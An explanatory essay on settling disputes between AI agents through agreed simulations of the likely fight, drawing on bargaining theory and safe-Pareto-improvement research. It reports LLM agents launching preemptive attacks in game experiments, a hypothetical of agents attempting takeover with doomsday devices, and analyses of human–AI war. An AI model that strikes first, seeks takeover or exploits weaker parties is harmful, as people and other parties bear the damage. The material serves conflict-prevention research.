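# Settling conflicts between AI agents by agreed simulation of the likely outcome

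## Why rational rivals fight although a deal would be cheaper

In a simulation settlement, parties in conflict agree to model the fight they would otherwise have and to accept terms based on the predicted result. The parties here are AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals over many steps, usually for a person or a firm. The simulator is whatever models the fight, such as a program, another agent or an institution. Its output, the verdict, is either a probability that each side wins or one simulated winner. No AI agents are known to have settled a dispute this way, so the evidence on whether they could comes from older work on why people and states fight, and from fields such as arms control, cryptography and the study of animal contests.

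AI agents can end up in conflict without being malicious. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that agents faithful to their users will inherit their users' rivalries, so their interests will partly overlap and partly clash. Owners may also adopt such agents to beat competitors, which could make conflicts faster and larger. Two agents that want the same block of computing capacity might sabotage each other's jobs until neither gets much use out of it. Both would have done better to split the capacity at the start, and the puzzle is why they might not.

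### The bargaining range

Political scientists have a standard model for this puzzle. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated war as a costly lottery in which the winner takes the prize. Let the prize be worth 1. If the two sides fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Win or lose, fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the prize. A can therefore expect p − cA from a fight, and B can expect 1 − p − cB. These are their fallbacks, what each can expect if it refuses a deal and fighting is its best remaining option.

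Suppose they divide the prize instead, with A getting a share x and B getting the rest. A prefers the division to fighting if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, meaning x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer a division to fighting whenever x is between p − cA and p + cB, an interval called the bargaining range.

Suppose A would win a fight with probability p = 0.7, and fighting would lose A cA = 0.1 and B cB = 0.15, measured as shares of the prize. Fighting is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.60 to A and 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 to B. A will accept any share above 0.60, and B will accept any division that leaves A less than 0.85, so both prefer a deal in that range to fighting. The width of the range, 0.25, equals cA + cB, the total that the two sides would lose by fighting. Changing p shifts the range without changing its width, so some deal is better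 for both sides whenever cA + cB is above zero.

The result depends on three assumptions, which Fearon considers mild. There must be one true probability that A wins, even if nobody knows it. Neither side must enjoy gambling for its own sake (a dislike of gambling widens the range of acceptable deals). The prize must also be divisible, though side payments or a lottery can substitute for dividing it. Mafia families, for example, have apparently avoided internal wars by drawing lots for construction contracts.

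A deal inside the range only has to be better than fighting for the weaker side, so it can still be a bad one. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, makes this point about humans bargaining with AI: a party that can impose heavy costs on another can push the other's fallback below what it would have had if the two had never met. In the example above, B gets between 0.15 and 0.40 of the prize, even if B owned all of it before A arrived.

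Fearon explains war between rational states mainly by two mechanisms. The first is private information that its holder has reasons to misrepresent. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides would like to promise peace but at least one will later gain by breaking the promise. On his account, many familiar explanations fail to address why states would choose war over a deal that is better for both. The absence of a world government, for example, explains only why they are free to fight. Nor is it enough that both sides expect to gain from war, since both could expect to gain more from a deal.

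### Disagreement about who would win

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. It can eliminate the range of deals that both sides would accept. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while B, which knows something about its own defences that A does not, puts A's chance at 0.4. A will take no less than 0.7 − 0.10 = 0.60, and B will concede no more than 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, so no division satisfies both. This happens whenever A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than cA + cB, the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so the smaller those losses are, the smaller the disagreement needed to start a fight.

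Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, argues that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of a conflict's likely outcome. On this view, rational rivals disagree only because one knows something the other doesn't. If they pooled their information, they would agree on the estimate and could see which deals both would prefer to fighting. But a weak side gains by claiming to be strong, so claims of strength are not very credible, and a strong side may lose its advantage by revealing why it is strong.

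Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and they turned down repeated offers of compromise. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two estimates could not both be right. Japan had far better intelligence on Russian forces than Russia had on Japan's, and it knew how much its own army had improved over the previous decade. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it said so, and a convincing explanation of how Japan meant to win would have helped Russia prevent it.

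In *The Sociology of Conflict* (1904), the sociologist Georg Simmel wrote that the most effective way to prevent a struggle is exact knowledge of the two sides' comparative strength, but that this knowledge is very often "only to be attained by the actual fighting out of the conflict". Information is therefore part of what the parties gain from a war, but they suffer terrible losses to get it.

A trusted simulation would supply the same information before the fight. Say the simulator has access to the private facts of both A and B and puts A's chance of winning at 0.6. If both sides adopt that number, A's minimum falls to 0.50 and B's maximum rises to 0.75, so there is again a range of deals that both prefer to fighting. Trust matters because B, which believed that A's chance was 0.4, has to accept an estimate that is worse for it. B should do so only if it believes that the simulator had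 all of B's information and other relevant information as well, and reasoned soundly from it.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. (He leaves out vastly stronger systems, which would lose so little by fighting that the model is of little use.) He expects the two sides to disagree unusually widely about who would win, because AI strength is unusually hard to judge. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, do not translate into odds of victory. The two sides would have no earlier wars against each other to learn from, and they might fight over information or control of networks, where there are few precedents. AI systems acquire their strategies in training, so even their developers have limited insight into how they will pursue a goal, and they can behave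 in surprising ways in situations unlike those they were trained on. Humans and AI systems also differ in physical make-up and speed of decision, which adds to the uncertainty.

Uncertainty about strength would not lead to disagreement if both sides were uncertain in the same way. Goldstein doubts they would be, because humans and AIs may analyse evidence very differently and humans are likely to be overconfident. Bluffing could also have more effect than usual when the two sides know so little to begin with.

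Only part of this applies to a dispute between two AI agents. Human overconfidence no longer matters, and the differences in make-up and speed should shrink. Two agents built on the same underlying model might well weigh evidence alike, and so disagree less than a human and an AI would. But the weak benchmarks, the missing track record and the odd behaviour in new situations remain, and they make simulation harder too. Goldstein recommends better capability tests and wargames of conflicts involving AI. A simulator would be a natural extension of both, but it would have to use an agent's properties to estimate the agent's probability of winning. If the agents cannot do this for each other, it is unclear whether a simulator can. It could be given access to both sides' secrets, but that would help only with disagreement caused by those secrets.

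### Rivals who agree on the odds

Even if both sides accept the simulator's estimate that A would win with probability 0.7, they can still fight, because the range of deals they both prefer to war depends on their costs as well as the odds. Suppose A is unsure whether B's cost of fighting is 0.15 or 0.02, and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. B will concede up to 0.85 if its cost is high and up to 0.72 if its cost is low. A can avoid war by demanding 0.72. But if A thinks there is a four-in-five chance that B's cost is high, a demand of 0.85 is worth 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.80 to A on average, where 0.60 is A's expected payoff from war. A therefore makes the larger demand and accepts a one-in-five risk of war. Fearon shows that this kind of gamble is rational under very broad conditions.

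A simulator could forecast some of these costs, such as machines lost or money spent. But a model of the battle can't show how much an agent minds those losses, because that depends on the agent's goals. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) extend Fearon's list of causes to artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities at or above the human level). They ask how an agent could prove to another how much it values peace relative to conflict, and suggest that agents might make copies of themselves for the other side to inspect. Inspection, if it works, would provide information that a forecast of the fight alone could not.

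Commitment problems remain even when both sides know everything. Fearon's illustration is a pair of gunslingers with no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the model, let A win with probability 0.85 if it strikes first and 0.55 if B does, with the same costs as before. A will attack unless the deal gives it at least 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75, and B will attack unless the deal leaves A at most 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70. Many divisions would still be better for both sides than war, but under any of them at least one side would gain by a surprise attack. An accurate simulation would only confirm to both sides that striking first is an advantage. The same is true of preventive war, where a side attacks now because it expects to be weaker later.

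In experiments, language models behave somewhat like the gunslingers. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), pairs of agents chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent were attacking while the other did nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The first attack ended the game, so the other agent could not retaliate later. Across 80 games with four models, 65% ended in an attack, nearly always in the first period. The share fell to 42.5% when the agents could exchange non-binding public messages. When they knew that the game had exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack.

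These agents had no hidden strengths and nothing to divide, so a simulation would have given them little useful information. Some attacked as a precaution, according to their recorded reasoning. This is evidence of how a few models respond to a bare description of a game, and it would be a stretch to read the 65% as a forecast for deployed agents. The results do suggest that agents of this kind will not reliably find the peaceful outcome just because it is better for both, and that talking sometimes helps.

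A commitment problem can also arise from the verdict itself. Suppose two sides cannot divide the prize and agree to a lottery for it. Clifton and colleagues point out that after the draw, the loser has no reason to concede unless something holds it to the result. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues on similar grounds that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war. A simulator that names a single winner has the same problem as the lottery. In the running example, if B lost, it would get nothing by conceding but could expect 0.15 by fighting.

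Clifton and colleagues add miscoordination to Fearon's two mechanisms. Say A has committed to accept no less than 0.80, and B has committed to concede no more than 0.65. Both demands lie inside the range of 0.60 to 0.85, so either would have been fine against a more flexible opponent, but together they produce a fight. Each side chose its demand without knowing the other's, and it can be rational to choose a tough one if the other side seems likely to give way. The two sides can learn from a verdict on the odds where the range lies, but not which point in it to pick. They could agree in advance on a rule that turns the verdict into a division, but A will favour rules that put its share near 0.85 and B will favour rules that put A's share near 0.60, so they may just clash over the rule instead. Clifton and colleagues suggest that agents make their commitments conditional, so that if their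 demands prove incompatible they try another bargaining procedure before fighting. A simulation settlement could plausibly serve as that procedure.

The remaining cause is a preference for conflict itself. A purely spiteful agent wants its rival to suffer, and an unforgiving one would rather punish forever than settle for less than it asked. Simmel made an exception for this case too, because there is no substitute to offer parties who fight for the sake of fighting. Clifton and colleagues think the extreme forms are unlikely in AI systems, but they worry about milder ones. One reason is that training that rewards an agent for outscoring its opponents could favour agents that accept a loss to inflict a bigger one.

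A milder taste for risk leaves room for a deal but narrows the range. Suppose A values a share x of the prize at x², so half the prize is worth only a quarter of the whole to it. Fighting is still worth 0.60 to A, but A now needs a share of about 0.77 to match that, so the range shrinks from 0.60–0.85 to roughly 0.77–0.85. The two sides' estimates of p must now agree much more closely for them to find a deal. A simulator whose forecasts leave them 0.1 apart would have been good enough for the original pair, but may not be for this one.

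## The proposal and its main versions

Proposals for a simulation settlement differ in detail, but a complete one would go through six steps:

1. Agree on the rules. The two sides choose a simulator, decide what the simulated fight includes, and settle how a verdict will turn into a division.
2. Bind both sides. Each commits to accept the result before anyone knows what it is, for example by handing the disputed resource to a program that both can inspect.
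3. Submit capabilities. Each side tells the simulator about its forces, defences and plans, ideally in a form that the other side can't read.
4. Run the model, probably many times, since a single run says little about the odds.
5. Issue the verdict.
6. Transfer the stakes.

Both sides have to commit to accepting the verdict before they share secrets or run the simulation. Otherwise the side that does badly would walk away, and a side that had learned the other's secrets could use them in a real fight.

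In the running example, a lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.7 is worth an average of 0.70 to A and 0.30 to B. War is worth an average of 0.60 to A and 0.15 to B, so the lottery saves each side what it would have lost by fighting.

### Simulation in place of bargaining

The simplest version replaces bargaining with the simulation. In informal online discussion of how AIs might cooperate, one writer suggested that two AIs about to go to war could choose a procedure that predicts the outcome, such as a simulated war or a real war over a hundredth of what is at stake, and commit in advance to accept the result. Another writer doubted this because two agents that know too little about each other to strike a bargain may also know too little to agree on sharing information first.

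The doubt is weaker when the disagreement is honest. In the earlier case, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.4. Each expects the simulator to confirm its estimate, so A expects 0.70 from a simulation and 0.60 from a war, while B expects 0.60 and 0.45. Both should therefore be glad to sign.

The sceptic has a stronger case when a side knows it is weaker than it looks. If B has been bluffing, a good simulator would expose it, so B may prefer to go on bluffing. A side with a secret weapon may also refuse the simulation for fear of revealing it. The usual answer is conditional disclosure, in which a side reveals its secret only to a party already bound not to exploit it.

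Researchers have often worked with a version that skips the simulation and takes as given the odds that a simulator would have to supply. Clifton and colleagues describe this version in an appendix as a costless lottery that gives each side the prize with the probability that it would have won the war. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses the same lottery as an example for two parties who would otherwise fight over territory. A July 2024 summary of that work, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton), adds that the probability must be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

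Even then, Macé and colleagues point out that one side might accept only a lottery weighted by the chance of victory, while the other accepts only an even one. In the running example, A would rather fight than take an even chance but would accept a lottery that gave it the prize with probability 0.62, so B has a reason to hold out for that lottery.

### Simulation after bargaining fails

A later version avoids this dispute by moving the simulation to the end of bargaining. The agents bargain as they would have anyway, and if they fail to agree, they honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni calls this "simulated conflict" and mentions single combat as an imperfect historical precedent. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, dated 20 April 2026, describes the proposal. DiGiovanni wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works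 on preventing catastrophic conflict between AIs.

In the earlier clash of commitments, A holds out for 0.80 and B refuses to concede more than 0.65. A simulated war spares both sides the damage of a real one, without requiring either to give up its view of a fair share. They must agree on a simulator, but it need not be perfect. If the simulated chance that A wins is between 0.60 and 0.85, the same interval as the bargaining range, both sides do better on average than by fighting. A particular run can still go against a side that would have won the real war.

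Simulated conflict is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022 for people who delegate a game to representatives and can't assign probabilities to how those representatives will play. The change is "safe" because people can see that it leaves no agent worse off without predicting how the bargaining will go or deciding how it should go.

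### Whether cheap failure leads to harder demands

However, making failed bargaining less harmful gives both sides a reason to demand more. In the earlier case, A could demand 0.72, which B would certainly accept, or 0.85, which B would accept only if fighting would do it a lot of harm. If refusal means a real war, worth 0.60 to A, the larger demand is better for A only if A thinks B is more than 48% likely to accept it. If refusal means a simulated war, worth 0.70 to A, the threshold falls to about 13%.

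B would change its behaviour too. It was willing to concede as much as 0.85 because a real war would leave it with 0.15. A simulated war gives it 0.30, so it should now refuse any demand above 0.70, and A should accept nothing below 0.70. If both sides reason this way, the bargaining range shrinks to a single point and the simulation replaces bargaining after all. B would gain from this if it would otherwise have conceded 0.80, but then A would do better not to sign.

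DiGiovanni accepts that agents will take part only if doing so doesn't encourage their counterparts to demand more. Outsiders are also at risk, because an agent that has raised its demands in the expectation of a simulation may meet a rival that won't simulate and end up in a real fight with it.

The proposed remedy is for agents to commit to bargain as if conflict were as bad for them as before. DiGiovanni offers two ways to make this precise. Under "participation independence", an agent's demands are the same as if the other side had refused to take part. Under "foreknowledge independence", they are the same as if the agent had known, before choosing its demands, that the other side would refuse. An agent meets the first condition but not the second if it demands 60% from participants and refusers alike, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that it faced a refuser.

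Agents that can read each other's code can check the first condition, because the code shows what a program would have demanded from a rival that refused to simulate. But it doesn't show why that demand was high. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the second condition is necessary, and reports that some researchers consider it important. Their view seems reasonable, because a rival facing the 60% demand gains nothing by refusing to simulate, but might have faced a lower demand if simulation had never been on offer.

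Another way to hold demands steady is to scale down the whole game, not just the losses from failure. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) gives an example in which the parties to a dispute over a seaway play a "token game". The moves have no effect of their own, but both parties have committed to act on the result. A payoff of v in part of the original game becomes 0.6v + 2. Every gap between payoffs shrinks by 40%, so a player who would have gambled in the original game should also gamble in the token game. Both players should therefore expect to reach the matching outcome, which is better than the original whenever v is below 5.

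This works only where there is room for improvement. If A and B might have agreed by themselves on a division of either 0.65 or 0.80, neither deal can be changed to make both sides better off. A rescaling of this kind that leaves both deals unchanged must also leave the war unchanged. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the method by letting players destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or sign insurance-like contracts with an outside party. They report that the extended method substantially outperforms earlier methods in their experiments.

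There is a little evidence on whether AI agents can be made to treat a minor loss like a serious one. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what the agent's owner cares about. For instance, an agent might care as much about preventing a rival from burning the rival's own money as about preventing it from spending that money to hurt the owner. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, and the owner is unharmed if it carries out the threat.

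Oesterheld and colleagues compared four ways of getting an agent to respond the same way to both threats. Scaffolding (software around the model that structures its work) did best, and fine-tuning (further training) also beat simple prompting. So telling an agent to bargain as if nothing had changed is probably a weak form of commitment. The experiments tested how agents respond to threats, and it may be harder to control how an agent chooses its own demands.

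### Programs that renegotiate

In DiGiovanni and colleagues' 2024 paper, two players make the commitment by submitting programs at the same time, and each program can read the other before choosing an action. Earlier work had shown that such programs can cooperate where ordinary players would not. For example, if both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither has a reason to switch to one that cheats. A stable outcome like this, among programs that can read or simulate one another before they act, is called a program equilibrium. But players can still submit programs that make incompatible demands.

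A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining program, called its default, and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. It first checks whether the other program also renegotiates, and plays its default if not. If the other program does renegotiate, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other. If both programs' rules pick the same improvement on that outcome, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise it plays its default.

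DiGiovanni's agenda gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but both propose that if the demands clash, each agent will try to take over without using a doomsday device. This makes the conflict less destructive, and a simulated war could replace the takeover attempt.

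An agent has reason to adopt such a program because it gains when a rival proposes the same improvement. If the rival doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different improvement, the agent plays as it would have anyway and loses nothing. This requires the agent to be sure that rivals won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, and to prefer renegotiating when that looks exactly as good as not renegotiating.

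The two sides may still propose different improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other player's program. A fixed rule then picks an efficient outcome from the overlap between the two sets, meaning that no other outcome in the overlap is better for one player without being worse for the other.

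With the right sets, each player gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome of the whole game. This floor is called the Pareto meet minimum. In the paper's example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, no meeting happens and both owners get 0. Each owner's worst efficient outcome is the other's favourite slot, worth 1, so each is guaranteed at least 1.

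The floor is so low because if A agreed to a fallback that gave B more than B would get by conceding everything, B could exploit this by rejecting the deals A likes best and waiting for the fallback. A can safely agree to fallback outcomes that give B no more than that, since B then has no reason to hold out for them.

In the running example the guarantee adds nothing, because a side that conceded everything would get none of the prize, and both A and B expect more than that from war. If fighting instead cost A 0.9 and B 0.5, war would be worth −0.2 to each, which is worse than surrender, and the guarantee would rule it out. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, where each side would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated. The theorem is about conflicts of that kind. In an ordinary war, agents might well agree to simulate, but the theorem doesn't ensure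 it, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players don't always have an incentive to go above the floor.

The remaining assumptions are demanding. Players must be able to read each other's programs perfectly and must commit independently, so that neither can influence the other by moving first. They must also know each other's payoffs, so the result does not cover cases with private information, which causes many wars. Macé and colleagues believe they can extend the result to these cases.

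In the agenda, DiGiovanni also acknowledges a flaw in the 2024 construction. A program built this way offers its fallback to any rival that uses the same general kind of program, however hard that rival bargains. The rival therefore has little to lose by demanding more, even though the program was meant to keep demands fixed. Making the offer conditional on the rival's restraint looks like an easy fix, but DiGiovanni had not yet confirmed that it works formally. Agents might also judge rivals by crude signs, such as whether they use these methods at all, and bargain harder against those that do.

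### Whether AIs could strike such deals

All these versions need a way to bind both sides. States have struggled with this because a country that disarms has to rely on its neighbours' promises. Some people expect powerful AIs to solve the problem. An AI in control of weapons might come with strong guarantees that it will follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. Rival AIs could inspect each other's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or jointly train a successor to enforce the deal. Neither side would need perfect proof that the other would comply, because a settlement much better than war is worth some risk of being cheated. On this view, small agreements would lead to larger ones until the parties gave up military competition for good.

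Critics reply that AI raises the stakes as it improves the means of enforcement. A side that fears losing everything without a deal may find the uncertainty intolerable and attack before a deal is ready. To answer this, the optimists would have to show that AI improves coordination faster than it increases the risk that one actor takes everything. They haven't shown this, and they concede that inspecting a model's weights doesn't by itself reveal how it will behave, that somebody could sabotage a jointly trained successor, and that one side might gain a decisive lead before anyone has worked out how to make the deal.

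DiGiovanni thinks AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early systems or their developers could rule them out by mistake. The agenda's contributors have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before seeing that the other had done the same. The successors could still avoid a real war by simulating one, but only if their locked-in instructions allow them to accept the result.

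## What the simulated fight must include

A side will accept a verdict only if accepting leaves it at least as well off as refusing would. The simulator therefore has to model the fight that would follow a refusal, which may differ from a fight between the two sides as they are today. If agent B's chances depend on a flaw in agent A's defences that A could fix before fighting, a simulation that includes the flaw will give B more than A needs to concede.

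### A secret exploit and an audit

Commenters in an informal online discussion came across this problem while arguing about two rivals, Alice and Bob. Bob may have an exploit, a hidden way to disable Alice's systems, which he can't show her without making it useless. One suggestion was that both sides declare their capabilities to a trusted arbiter, who would work out each side's odds of winning. A sceptic objected that a surprisingly good forecast for Bob would prompt Alice to look for the exploit. The reply was that both should first sign a treaty covering every possible result. Alice might then learn of the exploit, but she would still be held to the treaty's terms for losing to it.

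The sceptic then asked why Alice would sign when she could offer Bob fixed terms based on her own estimate of the odds. Bob would refuse only if he were stronger than she thought, in which case she should stall and search. A defender of the scheme answered that both sides should still prefer a simulated war, as long as it matched the real one closely enough, and the sceptic replied with a game.

Bob has an exploit with probability 1/2, and only he knows whether he does. He can surrender, propose arbitration or attack at once. If he surrenders or proposes arbitration, Alice can accept, fight immediately, or spend 3 on an audit that removes any exploit and then fight. War transfers 20 from the loser to the winner and also does 2 of damage to the winner and 10 to the loser. Alice always wins unless Bob has a working exploit, in which case each is equally likely to win. The arbiter transfers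 what the war would have transferred on average, without the damage.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice accepts a surrender | 20 | −20 |
| Arbitration, Bob has no exploit | 20 | −20 |
| Arbitration, Bob has an exploit | 0 | 0 |
| War, Bob has no exploit | 18 | −30 |
| War, Bob has an exploit (average) | −6 | −6 |
| War after an audit | 15 | −30 |

Suppose Bob always proposes arbitration. If Alice accepts, she gets 20 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 10. If she audits and fights, she gets 18 − 3 = 15 for certain. So she refuses, even though the arbiter is honest and has the correct odds for a war fought that day.

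Having the arbiter simulate the war after an audit instead wouldn't help. Bob would give up 20 whether or not he had an exploit, and if he had one he would rather attack without warning and get −6. Compromise terms fail as well. Bob will give up at most 6 if he has an exploit and at most 20 if he doesn't, since he loses only 20 by surrendering. Alice would therefore get at most 13 on average, which is less than 15.

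The sceptic found 17 Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own. In none of them do both sides always use the arbiter. They fall into three groups:

- **Alice gets 6 and Bob −18.** Bob always attacks at once. Alice gets 18 or −6 with equal probability, and Bob gets −30 or −6.
- **Alice gets 8 and Bob −14.** Bob always proposes arbitration when he has no exploit. When he has one, he proposes it a third of the time and attacks otherwise. One proposal in four then comes from a Bob with an exploit, so accepting is worth 0.75 × 20 = 15 to Alice, the same as auditing and fighting. She accepts four times in five, which leaves Bob averaging −6 with an exploit and −22 without.
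- **Alice gets 7 and Bob −13.** Bob attacks if he has an exploit and surrenders if he doesn't. Alice accepts the surrender, so she gets −6 or 20, and Bob gets −6 or −20.

The discussion went no further, but the same numbers rule out the first two groups if Alice behaves sensibly. In both groups, when Bob has no exploit, he does worse than the −20 he would get by surrendering, so he must expect Alice to reject some surrenders. She has no reason to, because accepting a surrender gives her 20 and fighting gives her at most 18.

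Suppose, then, that Alice always accepts a surrender. When Bob has no exploit, he will propose arbitration only if Alice is certain to accept, because any risk of war makes proposing worse than surrendering. But if she were certain to accept, Bob would always propose arbitration when he had an exploit. He would then have an exploit in at least half of all proposals, and Alice would do better to audit. Bob therefore surrenders when he has no exploit. Proposing arbitration would reveal that he has an exploit, so when he has one he attacks at once. This leaves only the third group, in which nobody uses the arbiter and the two sides fight half the time.

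### When the parties consent

Arbitration would work in this game if both sides committed to it before Bob knew whether he had an exploit, and if the treaty fixed the date whose forces the arbiter will simulate. Arbitration is then worth 10 to Alice and −10 to Bob on average, compared with 7 and −13 without it, so both gain 3 by signing. If the treaty didn't fix the date, Alice could audit after signing and get 20 − 3 = 17, while Bob would lose 20 every time, more than the 13 he loses on average without arbitration.

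The other change is to prevent Alice from auditing once she has received the invitation. She then chooses between arbitration, worth 10, and an unprepared war, worth an average of 6, so she accepts. She would gladly give up the option to audit, since she gets only 7 when she has it, but Bob must be able to see that she has given it up. He might prevent the audit himself by setting a deadline too short for one and attacking if it passes. Between AI agents, that deadline might have to be very short, because software can search software quickly.

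Even with the audit available, Alice would accept universal arbitration if the audit cost 8 or more, or if the chance of an exploit were no higher than 1/4. So arbitration is at risk of failing when secret weapons are common and countermeasures cost little. Conflicts fought with software exploits could well meet both conditions, which is a reason for agents to sign standing agreements before they have a particular dispute or weapon.

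### What each simulated side should know

A simulator that knows both sides' secrets could make the opposite mistake and let the simulated Alice prepare for a weapon that the real Alice would not have suspected. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) models a side's chance of winning as depending partly on whether the opponent chooses the right counter-strategy. Surprise then helps a side win, so a state may keep its capabilities secret and fight even if it could prove them without spending money or effort.

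A plan might win with probability 0.8 against an opponent preparing for something else, but only 0.4 against one that expected it. If the real opponent would be fooled, the plan's owner can expect 0.8 from a fight, minus what it loses by fighting. A simulator that lets the opponent see the plan will report 0.4, and the owner will regret agreeing to the simulation. One of Lindsey's examples is the Allied choice to land in Normandy in 1944. Normandy was further from Britain than Calais and had no deep-water port, but the Allies expected a weaker defence there and had secretly developed mobile harbours. A wargame in which the German commanders knew about the harbours would have simulated different conditions from those of the real invasion.

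Forces that don't exist can affect the outcome too. In 1943 the Allies pretended to have a large army in the eastern Mediterranean, ready to attack Greece, which drew some German forces away from Sicily, the real target. A simulator that knew the army was fictitious would still have to let the simulated Germans guard against it. Each simulated side should have the knowledge, suspicions and time to prepare that its real counterpart would have. This is much harder than comparing two lists of forces, because the simulator has to predict what each side would believe.

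### Arming for the verdict

A treaty signed early gives both sides time to build up their strength before the simulation. If shares depend on simulated strength, a side can still get a larger share by becoming stronger, even though neither side expects to fight. In the running example, raising A's simulated chance of winning from 0.70 to 0.75 would be worth 0.05 of the prize to A, so A should be willing to use resources worth up to that much to raise it.

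Making disputes less dangerous can encourage arming. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) treats the risk of war as a punishment for arming. In its model, two sides each secretly decide whether to pay for arms, then bargain over a prize worth 1. If they go to war, each has an even chance of winning if both or neither armed. If only one armed, it is more likely than not to win. War destroys part of the prize.

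Meirowitz and colleagues compare three institutions. In the first, the sides simply make demands, and they fight if the demands are incompatible. In the second, they first hold direct talks and tell each other how strong they are. For any given level of arming, the talks make peace more likely, but this makes arming safer, so both sides arm more often. When arms are neither very cheap nor very expensive and a strong side has a large enough advantage, the extra arming causes more wars than the talks prevent.

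The third institution is a mediator to whom each side reports its strength in confidence. When a strong side faces a weak one, the mediator sometimes proposes an equal split. The strong side accepts because it can't tell whether its rival is also strong. This makes being weak less of a disadvantage, while a strong side gets no more than it could expect from fighting, so arming and war both become less common. When both sides claim to be strong, the mediator must sometimes walk away and let war happen, because otherwise weak sides would have no reason to be honest.

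The first three rows of the table below apply these results to an example in which arms cost 0.06, a strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.75, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. The row for direct talks assumes that talks prevent one in six wars between two armed sides. The last two rows extend the model to a binding simulator with access to each side's true strength, a case that Meirowitz and colleagues did not study.

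| Arrangement | Chance that each side arms | Chance of war | Average value to each side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demands only | 40% | 16% | 0.460 |
| Direct talks | 48% | 19% | 0.452 |
| Confidential mediator | 36% | 11% | 0.467 |
| Simulator, shares equal to the odds | 100% | 0% | 0.440 |
| Simulator, smaller reward for strength | 29% | 0% | 0.483 |

The simulator that divides the prize by the odds prevents every war but leaves both sides worse off than they would be with no institution. Arming raises a side's share from 0.50 to 0.75 if its rival is weak, and from 0.25 to 0.50 if its rival is strong. Either way it gains 0.25 and costs 0.06, so both sides always arm, then split the prize equally, as they would have if neither had armed. Once armed, each side still prefers the simulation to war, so the rule seems better than it is if we look only at the dispute and ignore the earlier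 spending on arms.

In the last row, a strong side gets only 0.56 against a weak one, just enough for the gain from arming to cover its cost. A strong side that knew its rival was weak would refuse to sign, because it could expect 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 from a war. If it doesn't yet know, it will sign as long as there is at least a 2 in 7 chance that its rival is strong. Some arming must therefore remain, or strong sides would stop signing.

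To remove the incentive completely, both sides would have to bind themselves before either armed, for example to an equal split whatever their strength. Each would then get 0.50. But a side that secretly armed and broke the agreement could expect 0.60 − 0.06 = 0.54, so the agreement needs enforcement that works against a party that has grown stronger. Meirowitz and colleagues show that without such enforcement, hidden arming can't fall to zero, because if nobody armed, each side would gain by arming in secret. They also prove that an institution with no inside information and no money of its own to pay the parties can't produce less arming than their mediator does. A simulator can do better in this example only because it sees the true strengths and both sides have committed to its terms.

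The division rule also matters when both sides can see each other's arms. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares rules for dividing contested land. One rule gives each side what it could expect from a fight plus half of what they jointly save by avoiding it. Another, called equal sacrifice, starts from the best deal each side could hope for and makes both give up the same amount. Between similar rivals, equal sacrifice leads to less arming than the first rule because the threat of war affects the division less directly. This may not hold when the rivals are very different.

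However, this advantage depends on extra land being worth less to a side the more it already has. In the running example, every part of the prize is worth the same and the two rules give identical shares, so switching between them would not reduce arming.

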